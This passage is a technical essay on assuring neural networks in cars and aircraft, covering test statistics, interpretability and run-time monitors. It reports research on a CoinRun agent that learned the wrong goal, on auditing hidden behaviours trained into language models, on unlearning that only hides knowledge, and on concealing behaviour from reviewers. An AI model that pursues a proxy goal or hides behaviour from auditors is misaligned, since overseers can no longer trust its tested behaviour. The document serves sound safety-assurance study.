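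### Hoeffding's inequality and the 26,393 samples

Pai sets requirements for the sign detector on individual images as well as on whole approaches. The target miss rate per image is 10%, and under Pai's model the system still meets its objective at rates up to 12.4%. Testers therefore need to know how far their measured rate could be from the true rate.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit for any average of independent samples whose values lie between 0 and 1. If *R* is the true miss rate, *R̂* the measured one and *t* the tolerance, then

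$$P(|\hat R - R| > t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

is enough to keep the chance of a larger error below δ. Pai sets *t* to 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and δ to 0.001. The result is 26,393 samples. If the network misses at most 10% of them, its true rate is very probably no higher than 11.2%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is, so it is safe to use, but it requires more samples than necessary. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer. For a miss rate near 10%, it gives about 6,800. The excess is far greater for rare failures. Measuring the rate of missed signs to within 1 in 10,000, half the objective, would require 380 million approaches under Hoeffding's inequality, whereas the failure-free formula requires 15,000 to support the objective itself.

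The more serious limitation is that *R* is an average over all the images the camera captures. Suppose the network misses the sign in every image when it is wet and lit from behind, and this happens on 1 approach in 1,000. A sample of 26,393 images would contain about 26 such images, which would raise the measured miss rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The network would pass, but this cause alone would make the system miss signs at five times the permitted rate.

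Testers can put an upper bound on the miss rate in a particular condition if they collect a full sample in that condition. Covering 20 conditions would take more than half a million images, and the testers would still have to think of including wet signs lit from behind. Failure-free testing of whole approaches also measures an average across conditions, but it would probably expose this fault, because 15,000 approaches would include about 15 such signs. A fault that appears on 1 approach in 10,000 would have a 22% chance of never coming up in the same test.

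### Dependent trials and changed conditions

All three calculations assume independent trials, but successive camera images are not independent. At 12 images per approach, 26,393 images come from about 2,200 approaches. If the images in each approach all succeed or fail together, there are only about 2,200 independent samples. The tolerance then grows from 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, and a measured rate of 10% no longer rules out a true rate above 12.4%. Taking each of the 26,393 images from a separate approach would restore the guarantee, but a team with that many approaches could test the real objective directly and even allow for one missed sign.

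Whole approaches can depend on each other too. If a team tests 150 combinations of sign and weather 100 times each, it has 15,000 approaches but perhaps only 150 independent trials. With no misses, those trials would support an upper bound of about 2% on the miss rate, which is a hundred times the objective.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to possibly correlated trials by adding a second unknown, the probability that a trial fails if the one before it failed. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, believe that dependence hardly matters when failures are absent or rare, but call for more study. Their caution is justified. If nine out of ten failures are followed by another, failures come in runs that average ten. The same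 number of trials then gives only a tenth as many separate chances to see a failure, so testers need about 150,000 trials instead of 15,000.

Distribution shift, a difference between the test conditions and those in use, can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose a detector misses half of all signs in fog and none in clear weather. At a test airport with fog on 1 approach in 10,000, it misses 1 sign in 20,000 and has a 47% chance of passing the 15,000-approach test. At an airport with fog on 1 approach in 100, the same detector misses 1 sign in 200, which is 25 times the objective. The calculation was correct for the test airport, but the result does not apply to an airport with more fog.

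Neither more tests at the first airport nor a more cautious prior would correct this, because the assessor formed the prior with the old conditions in mind. Pai proposes describing the operating domain carefully and limiting the claim to a period in which the mix of inputs should stay stable. Reviewers then need a way to check that conditions have stayed the same.

### Why a new version restarts the count

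Each of these claims applies to one frozen model. Retraining can change any of the weights, so a network that handles the missed sign after retraining may now miss others that it used to detect. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, where a fix can add a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault makes the system. Testers can find out how much worse only by running the new version for a long time.

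This is a serious problem for products that receive regular updates. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars drive 1.8 million miles a month. A carmaker that retrains monthly would need more than 15,000 such cars to drive 275 million miles with each version.

Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. Suppose a developer retrains after every failed test, and each new detector misses signs at exactly the maximum permitted rate. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so after 14 attempts there is about an even chance that one has passed by luck. Reviewers therefore need to see the failed tests as well as the successful one.

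### Carrying evidence over

Developers are reluctant to discard all their old miles, and usually have some reason to think the new version is at least as good. Zhao and colleagues turn this into a number, φ, the probability that version B fails no more often than version A. They again take the worst case among all the priors that fit. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show at 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. To make the same claim for version B, the developer needs:

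| Confidence that B is no worse than A (φ) | Further miles for B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles. At 80%, B needs more miles than A did, because A's assessment started with 90% belief in a very strict goal, while B's started with only the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. A very long failure-free record for A can even increase the miles that B needs, because the worst-case explanation is increasingly that A is exceptionally good and B is not.

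Justifying φ is the hard part. A developer could compare the two versions on the same recorded inputs, but would need a great many inputs to support 99% confidence about rare failures. Better average accuracy is not enough, because a network can improve on common inputs while getting worse on rare ones.

Recent work has made more progress with changed conditions than with changed networks. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider the example of an unchanged car that has driven through winter and will now drive in summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they set φ to 90%. They conclude that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter driving adds less and less.

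This is more sensible than counting old evidence fully or not at all, but the exact weight given to the old evidence needs checking. For 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper gives a guaranteed confidence of 84.4%. Zhao and colleagues' single-version formula gives 82.7% for the same figures, and a prior with that result satisfies all the paper's conditions, so the guaranteed minimum cannot be higher than 82.7%. The step from 14% and 9% to φ = 90% is also a judgement. Summer has fewer difficult situations overall, but if the network's weakness is low sun through leaves, summer could still be worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

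Another option is to release each version gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", which combines staged deployment with conservative predictions for a limited period ahead. A small fleet drives first, and its failure-free miles justify a larger fleet for the next period. The public still bears some risk while evidence accumulates, but few people are exposed when least is known about the new version.

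## Inspecting what the network has learned inside

A network can pass every test its developers design and still have learned the wrong rule. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published a clear example, in which they used reinforcement learning to train a network to play the computer game CoinRun. The network learned to run and jump past obstacles to a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skilfully.

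During training, "go to the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favoured the intended rule. Even millions of further tests on levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two rules. A single level with the coin elsewhere could expose the fault, but somebody has to think of moving it. A reviewer who looks inside the network might see which rule it learned without having to guess the right test.

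Inspection could support three claims, from weakest to strongest:

- The network contains a feature, an internal quantity that rises and falls with something recognisable, such as a coin in view.
- The feature causes the output.
- No other mechanism in the network can produce the hazardous output.

A network that steers towards the right-hand wall may also contain a coin feature, so finding that feature would not have revealed the fault in CoinRun. A reviewer needs to establish the last claim to rule out a hazard by inspection alone.

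### Rules from weights and rules from behaviour

Researchers have tried to turn networks into readable rules since at least the 1990s. Kurd and Kelly distinguish two approaches. Decompositional methods work from the network's structure, down to single neurons and weights. Pedagogical methods infer a rule from its inputs and outputs.

Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and b = −1, and its inputs are a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, both suitably scaled. The unit switches on when twice the speed exceeds the distance by more than 1. An engineer can tell from the weights that this means "too fast for the distance". A pedagogical method would instead feed in thousands of pairs of speed and distance, record the outputs and fit a rule to them.

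For CoinRun, the fitted rule could easily be "move towards the coin", because that describes every successful run on the original levels. An inferred rule has the same gaps as the inputs used to infer it, which supports Kurd and Kelly's view that probing from outside is not enough. The problem for decompositional methods is that ordinary networks spread their behaviour across the weights, and a unit in a later layer may combine hundreds of simple rules into something nobody can name.

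### A network made of readable rules

*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) describes a network whose parts have a meaning from the start. Experts write initial if-then rules, and an algorithm converts them into a network. Training refines these rules and adds new ones. Engineers then extract the rules, check them for hazards, and correct them or train the network further. Learning may continue after release, but it can only adjust values within limits set in advance and cannot change the network's structure.

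The version they developed for critical uses, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), builds on a fuzzy self-organising map. A fuzzy rule can apply partly, to a degree between 0 and 1. If rule *i* applies to degree μᵢ and recommends the output rᵢ, a network of this type typically produces the weighted average

$$y = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i r_i}{\sum_i \mu_i}$$

Suppose one rule for a jet engine recommends a vane angle of 20 degrees at a compressor speed near 80%, and another recommends 10 degrees near 90%. At 84%, the rules might have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a weighted average of 16 degrees. A weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages. If later learning can move the first angle only between 18 and 22 degrees and the second only between 8 and 12, the output between these speeds will stay between 8 and 22 degrees, regardless of what data the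 system learns from.

This limits both the outputs and the effect of further learning. It can also support the claim that no other mechanism exists, because the rules are the whole computation. Engineers must still decide whether 8 to 22 degrees is safe for the engine.

In *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005), Kurd and Kelly tried the network on a simulated engine, where learning let the controller adapt to wear. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), they wrote that the design allows certified learning in high-criticality roles, but this was their belief about what the design made possible, not a regulator's approval.

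In a later, more cautious paper, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues concede that safety engineers cannot practically work out such limits for controllers with several inputs. A likely reason is that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With five ranges per input, covering every combination takes 5 rules for one input but 15,625 for six.

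Fixed limits can also become wrong. The paper's example is the margin from surge, a disturbance of the airflow that can destroy an engine. The controller normally keeps a margin of 6.6%, but Kurd and colleagues would accept 1% when the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. A network held to the normal limit would follow its rules and still withhold thrust that the pilot needs. A reviewer inspecting the rules would notice this only if they had thought of that emergency.

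### What single neurons represent

Processing camera images requires far more than a few dozen readable rules, so researchers who study large networks look for features after training. One neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which helped persuade many researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents concepts by combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

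Researchers trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to untangle such mixtures by re-expressing the network's activity as a larger set of features. This complicates a safety review because the features belong to an approximation of the network rather than to the network that will run in the vehicle.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most of this untangling is unnecessary. Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped outlines. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A neuron's positive and negative outputs can mean different things, so each neuron has two "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one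 main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and notes that the shares depend on how many weak responses one counts and on what counts as "one thing". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted in 2023, though many readers compared them. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, too small to explain the increase, though some of it may come from a looser criterion. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a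 single meaning too loose.

Other studies tested whether descriptions of neurons predict anything, which is a good test because the descriptions could fail it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

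The 95% is less impressive for rare events. If a neuron fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and the prediction is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, about 50 of every 51 predictions that it will fire are false. Still, there is now strong evidence that researchers can find recognisable features in large networks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do.

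### Whether a feature causes the output

A neuron that is easy to interpret may have little influence on the network's output. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers. Deleting the easily interpreted ones, such as "cat neurons", barely changed performance. To show that a feature matters, researchers therefore have to change it, or the input it responds to, and see whether the output changes.

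An older experiment with an image classifier is still a good model for a safety review. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes how researchers mapped what a network used to tell frying pans from woks, and found that noodles counted as evidence for a wok. They then added noodles to the corner of images, which fooled the network 45% of the time. Inspection suggested a specific fault, and an ordinary test confirmed it without relying on anyone's interpretation of a neuron. If inspection showed that a pedestrian detector relied on the stripes of a crossing, the team would know to test it on people who cross elsewhere.

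Researchers can also change activity inside the network and see whether the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and the team found active features for pre-eclampsia, a diagnosis the question did not mention. When they suppressed those features, the suggestion changed. This is good evidence that the features helped cause the suggestion in that case, but the team obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

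In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. They checked their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated summary of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. A reviewer tracing a hazard needs to know what a neuron does to the output, so a list of its triggers alone could be misleading.

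### Ruling out other mechanisms

Shone and Dunlap found that a language model usually recalls a fact through several paths, and that many neurons usually have to be changed to make it get the fact wrong. If a hazardous response also has several paths, engineers could find one, disable it and leave the hazard in place. Switching off a single neuron may also have no visible effect, even if that neuron contributes to the response.

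Averages can hide rare mechanisms too. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a reviewer can concentrate on the strong activations most of the time. But if the average loss per token were 2.0, the rise would be 0.058, which could come from a tiny increase on every token or from an increase of 10 on 1 token in 170. In the second case, the model would rate the right answer on those rare tokens about 22,000 times less likely than before.

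Nanda objects, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding parts of what neurons do cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something dangerous only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Larger models may also be harder to read in one respect. inneratom-ai (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026) found across 23 language models that bigger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest.

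The choice of inputs matters as much as the number of neurons. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description based on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. On the original CoinRun levels, the coin and the right-hand wall appear together, so a neuron that detects the wall could easily be labelled "coin". The researcher would have to move the coin to correct the label, and that same test exposes the fault without any inspection of the network. A dishonest developer can also use cryptography to hide behaviour even from a reviewer who reads every weight.

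Small networks offer better prospects for inspection, and many flight-control functions are small. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the language model GPT-6 Astra inferred from another network's weights that the network had been trained to play Pong. Astra also repaired a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights. The article cautions that the networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra, which is a serious limitation for inspecting frontier models but less so for a controller with 300 units. Recognising a network's purpose is still much easier than listing everything it might do wrong. If engineers can write down a property, a solver can rule out violations of it in a small network without anyone understanding the network's neurons.

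### Using inspection in a review

The Goodfire and Anthropic neuron studies examined language and image models, not networks that steer vehicles or aircraft. Their most useful result for a safety review may concern changes between versions of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. Selected neurons were less successful at detecting harmful text, usually doing worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

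The same study found that most of the "unlearning" methods it tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A reviewer who saw only the model's lower test scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Similarly, when carmakers retrain a detector to fix a fault, the fault may be gone or may just no longer appear in the tests. Comparing neurons before and after retraining could show which parts of the network changed and suggest conditions to test again, but it would not justify counting the old version's failure-free miles toward the new version's record.

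## Limiting the behaviour while the system runs and learns

When proof, testing and inspection all leave gaps, engineers can still restrict what a learned function is able to do by adding a run-time monitor. This is a separate, simpler mechanism that checks the machine in use and overrides the function before it causes a hazard. The monitor's task is easier than the network's because it only has to determine whether the car could still stop in time, not the best way to drive. It also has to be right only in the situations that arise, whereas a proof has to cover all of them in advance.

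### How a monitor and a backup controller work

A monitor needs something to switch to. This is the backup controller, a conventional program with a modest aim, such as stopping the car, which engineers verify by ordinary methods. Several times a second, the following happens:

1. The monitor measures the state of the machine, such as its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
2. It calculates the worst state the machine could reach by the next check, whatever the learned function commands.
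3. It works out whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If so, the learned function stays in control. If not, the backup takes over at once.
5. The learned function gets control back only after the machine has regained a comfortable margin. Otherwise control could switch back and forth many times a second.

The machine starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and each check ensures that the backup will still be able to recover at the next check. The machine therefore never reaches an unrecoverable state, even if the network's outputs are random. A barrier function uses the same reasoning, but this method requires no proof about the network.

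*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge.

### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Once the brakes act, it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A monitor that switches only when an obstacle is 40 metres away will switch too late, because the car keeps moving towards the obstacle before the brakes act.

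The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, say, and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to respond. For up to half a second the car still follows the network's last command, which at worst is full acceleration. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay, *a* the strongest acceleration and *b* the braking rate, the distance needed is

$$D = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}$$

With *a* = 3, the car covers 10.4 metres during the delay and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 46.2 metres to stop, for a total of 56.6 metres. The backup must take over as soon as a check finds less clear road than that. Under the 40-metre rule, the car could hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

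Every number in the formula is an assumption that somebody has to justify. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, the stopping distance rises to 87 metres. If the sensor has a range of 60 metres, the monitor has to treat the road beyond that as blocked and hold the car to about 16 metres per second, even when the road is empty.

A car's backup can be to stop, because a stationary car is usually safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so its backup has to keep it flying, and its monitor has to switch to the backup early enough to leave room for a turn or a climb.

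### False alarms and missed alarms

A monitor designed for the worst case will often intervene when nothing is wrong. At 72 km/h, drivers routinely stay less than 56 metres behind the car ahead, because that car is moving too and cannot stop instantly. A monitor that treated that car as stationary would brake hard on busy roads. Engineers can shorten the required following distance by assuming that the car ahead will brake no harder than some limit, but the distance may then be too short if that car hits a lorry and stops dead.

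Some false alarms come during emergencies. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were trying to recover from a major upset in May 1997. The software that checked for faulty readings treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the flight displays. The roll rate was real, and the pilots lost their instruments during the recovery.

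Rushby's example of a missed alarm is an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two engines flamed out, and the crew found some tanks critically low on fuel. Both fuel-control computers had fault indications. Control passed to the one rated healthier, but it could not send its outputs to the data bus. Other backup systems did not activate because the computers' own reports did not show that both had failed.

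Neither aircraft used a learned function, so these were failures of conventional monitoring. Rushby argues that checking individual requirements is seldom effective, because software rarely violates them even when the whole system is in a bad state. Checking the assumptions in the safety case is better. For the A340, one such assumption would be that the computer in control can send its outputs.

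Rushby also considers a monitor that switches a damaged aircraft to a special control mode, and adds the risk of failing to switch when necessary to the risk of switching needlessly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 flight in a million needs this mode and either error destroys the aircraft. A monitor that never switched would lose one aircraft in a million flights. A monitor that always switched when necessary, but also switched needlessly on 1 flight in 100,000, would lose ten. The monitor can therefore reduce losses only if needless switching is less frequent than the emergencies it is meant to handle.

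### Safe switchover

Switching to a backup can itself be dangerous. Suppose a learned controller has been holding a tail surface at 6 degrees to compensate for a damaged wing. A backup designed for an undamaged aircraft might command 0 degrees, and the aircraft would lurch. Engineers can blend the two commands over a second or two, but the learned function still has some influence during the blend. For the car above, a one-second blend would add roughly 20 metres to the distance at which the monitor has to act.

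### The case for conventional guards

The stopping-distance monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the network that steers the car, and the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will treat the road as clear and let the car continue, even though its arithmetic is correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby call any component that checks another one in operation a "guard", and they want safety to rest on guards that use no machine learning. They define assurance as requiring a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. Testing alone cannot support a very low bound, so engineers also need to understand how the system works inside. They consider this infeasible at present for learned functions. The safety case should therefore give the network little or no credit and rely on a simpler component that people can understand and verify.

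They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" view, which tries to justify confidence in the network itself through careful training, testing and analysis. They accept that real designs will fall between the two, and compare several:

| What checks the learned system | Can engineers assure the whole? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Everything depends on the network |
| A guard that uses the same learned perception | No | It misses whatever the perception misses |
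| A guard that uses several different learned perception systems | Weakly | Hard scenes may defeat all of them |
| A conventional backup with its own simple sensing | Yes | Crude and possibly frequent interventions |
| The previous two together | Yes | More complex, and the layers must not trigger each other needlessly |

The last design resembles a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back into a safe range, and a separate shutdown system guarantees that the plant can stop. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest evidence. In a car, the main network might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple radar backup would detect an unidentified obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A cautious middle layer could change lanes earlier, so the car would rarely brake hard.

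A simple guard also makes the combined risk easier to estimate. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two networks, because the same hard scene may cause both to fail. Rushby describes a result by Littlewood and Rushby that avoids this problem when the second component is simple enough to be free of faults. A fault-free guard never fails, however hard the scene, so both components can fail together only if the guard has a fault. If the network fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guard contains any relevant fault, the risk that both fail on a given demand is at most about one in a million. Nobody could plausibly claim such a low chance of faults for a large network. Engineers still have to justify both numbers, and Rushby expects the most likely flaw to be a guard that correctly checks the wrong property.

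Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise several good objections to this position. Automatic emergency braking, the obvious conventional guard for a car, deals mainly with obstacles straight ahead, but one US study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at junctions. Better perception would detect danger earlier and allow gentler responses, but it requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are torn between guards they can assure, which may be unacceptably crude, and guards that behave well but that nobody can assure.

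A possible answer is that although accidents have many causes, a car has only a few last-second responses, mainly braking and swerving. This makes it easier to choose a response, but not to detect the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar and emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. A separate detector would then have to reliably recognise which conditions apply.

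The claim that engineers cannot assure learned functions directly is too sweeping for small networks. Zakrzewski's method bounds the error of a fuel gauge over its whole range, and Bak and Tran proved that a rounded version of ACAS Xu avoids collisions at certain speeds. The claim does hold for camera images of a street, because nobody can write down the property to prove. The guard-based approach therefore works best where conventional instruments can measure the hazard, as with position, speed or structural load. It is weakest for hazards that the system must first recognise, such as pedestrians, even though a guard is most needed there.

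### Why learning in operation is harder

The discussion so far could apply to a frozen model. If the learned function keeps learning in flight, the version flying is not the one engineers tested. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reported that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, and warned that a controller able to rescue a damaged aircraft could also make an undamaged one unflyable.

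Wilkinson and colleagues explain why tests cannot determine whether the learned behaviour contributes to hazards. Each quantity that the system learns can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many possible versions of the system, even if the range is narrow. Testers also cannot know what output to expect, because it depends on what the system has learned so far, which they cannot observe.

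Infinitely many versions rule out testing each one, but not proof. Take a lane-keeping car that learns what share *k* of its offset *x* to correct at each step, while gusts push it by up to 0.4 metres:

$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-k)\,x + \text{gust}$$

If a limiter keeps *k* between 0.4 and 1.6, then 1 − *k* lies between −0.6 and 0.6. A car within 1 metre of the centre can be at most 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 metre away after the next step, so it stays within 1 metre even if *k* changes at every step. Without the limiter, learning might drive *k* to 2.5, and the car would swing further out each time. Rushby recommends this kind of proof for controllers that learn all the time, so that learning affects performance but not safety.

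Alternatively, the learned part could take control only in an emergency. Rushby thinks the standard of proof could then be lower, since the aircraft would otherwise be doomed, but the decision to switch becomes critical. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007) similarly requires a benefit without any increase in risk. An adaptive controller should behave much like a conventional one wherever the conventional one is safe, and improve on it only where it is not.

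### Five safety objectives

Wilkinson and colleagues turned these concerns into five objectives, with a learning flight controller in mind:

| Objective | Suggested means |
|---|---|
| The learning is stable and settles on an answer | Mathematical proof during development, such as a Lyapunov function, with stated limits on inputs, learned values and settling time |
| It remains stable and settles in flight | Limits on learned values and inputs, and a monitor with a recovery procedure |
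| The learned part controls the aircraft only when appropriate | Automatic rules for engaging and disengaging, based on the aircraft's condition |
| Engaging or disengaging causes no dangerous jolt | Gradual blending, and learning in the background before taking control |
| The system does not learn from noise or drift away from a good solution | Ignoring small errors, and learning only when the aircraft's movements are informative |

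The last objective addresses the difficulty of learning the effect of an aircraft's tail when the controller works well and the tail barely moves. Suppose each degree of tail movement changes the aircraft's pitch acceleration by 2 units, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.1. A movement of 5 degrees produces a measured change of about 10 units, so the system can estimate the tail's effect to within 1%. In smooth flight the tail may move by only 0.05 degrees. The change is then 0.1 units, no larger than the possible sensor error, and the estimate could be anything from 0 to 4 units per degree. Jacklin suggests that engineers either add small deliberate movements, which make the flight less smooth, or switch learning off when the control error is low.

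The objectives identify the right problems but are not a finished method. Wilkinson and colleagues call their table incomplete. They also say reviewers would need two techniques that did not exist at the time, one to group the possible learned states into a manageable number of classes and another to measure how many of those states the verification has covered.

### NASA's F-15 flights

NASA had already flown a learning controller on a heavily modified F-15 in 2006. The goal was to keep a damaged aircraft controllable without giving the software information about what had broken. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the design. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft respond like a reference model, a set of equations for an aircraft that handles well. Three small neural networks,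 for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to the controller's commands. When the aircraft's response differed from the reference model, the networks changed their weights until the difference shrank.

The team set fixed limits on the networks' weights and prevented small errors from causing any learning. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (2007) gives the threshold as 120% of the errors that occurred in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The networks ran on a computer with no duplicate, so the worst likely failure was a "hardover", a sudden, sustained command that pushes a control surface as far as it will go. If a monitor detected trouble, the aircraft reverted to conventional control.

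The original monitor switched too late, for the same reason as the 40-metre braking rule. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) reports that the monitor disengaged the networks when a measured quantity, such as acceleration, crossed a limit. In one simulated hardover it triggered at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft was already pitching up and the load peaked at about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not trigger, and the team judged that response unacceptable too.

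The team therefore added a monitor that checked the networks' commands instead of the aircraft's response. It placed a slowly moving window around each command, within which the command could change at any speed. A command that kept moving in one direction reached the edge and could then move only as fast as the window. Learning then stopped, and the networks disengaged after 0.1 seconds in pitch or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw. With this "floating limiter", the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

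The limiter was sometimes too sensitive. In a few simulations of severe failures, it disengaged the networks almost as soon as they took over. Bomben and colleagues found no needless disengagements in flight with normal piloting, and a few with aggressive flying. The limiter's settings depended on the type and size of the simulated failure. NASA could choose them in advance because its own engineers triggered the failures, but after real damage nobody would know which settings to use.

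The flights simulated two kinds of damage. Either the left half of the tail, which controls both pitch and roll, was stuck in position, or a change to the small forward wings made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Two pilots rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10, with mixed results. With the left half of the tail stuck at its normal position, one pilot rated the first phase of tracking a turning target at 5 without learning and 3 with it. In formation flight with the same failure, the other pilot's rating for precise sideways control worsened from 4 without learning to 7 with it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that learning generally improved the pitch response in formation flight but led to a tendency towards roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections sustain the movement they are meant to stop.

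The results for reduced stability were better. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured stability margins, which indicate how much the control loop could change before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees of one oscillation. The last two columns convert the report's gain margins into the loss of control strength that the loop could tolerate:

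| Forward-wing setting (normal is 1.0) | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning | Tolerable loss of strength, no learning | Tolerable loss of strength, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47° | 47° | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 41° | 47° | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 17° | 46° | 18% | 44% |

Without learning, the margins shrink quickly as the simulated damage gets worse, but with learning they stay fairly steady. This is good evidence that the networks compensated for this kind of damage.

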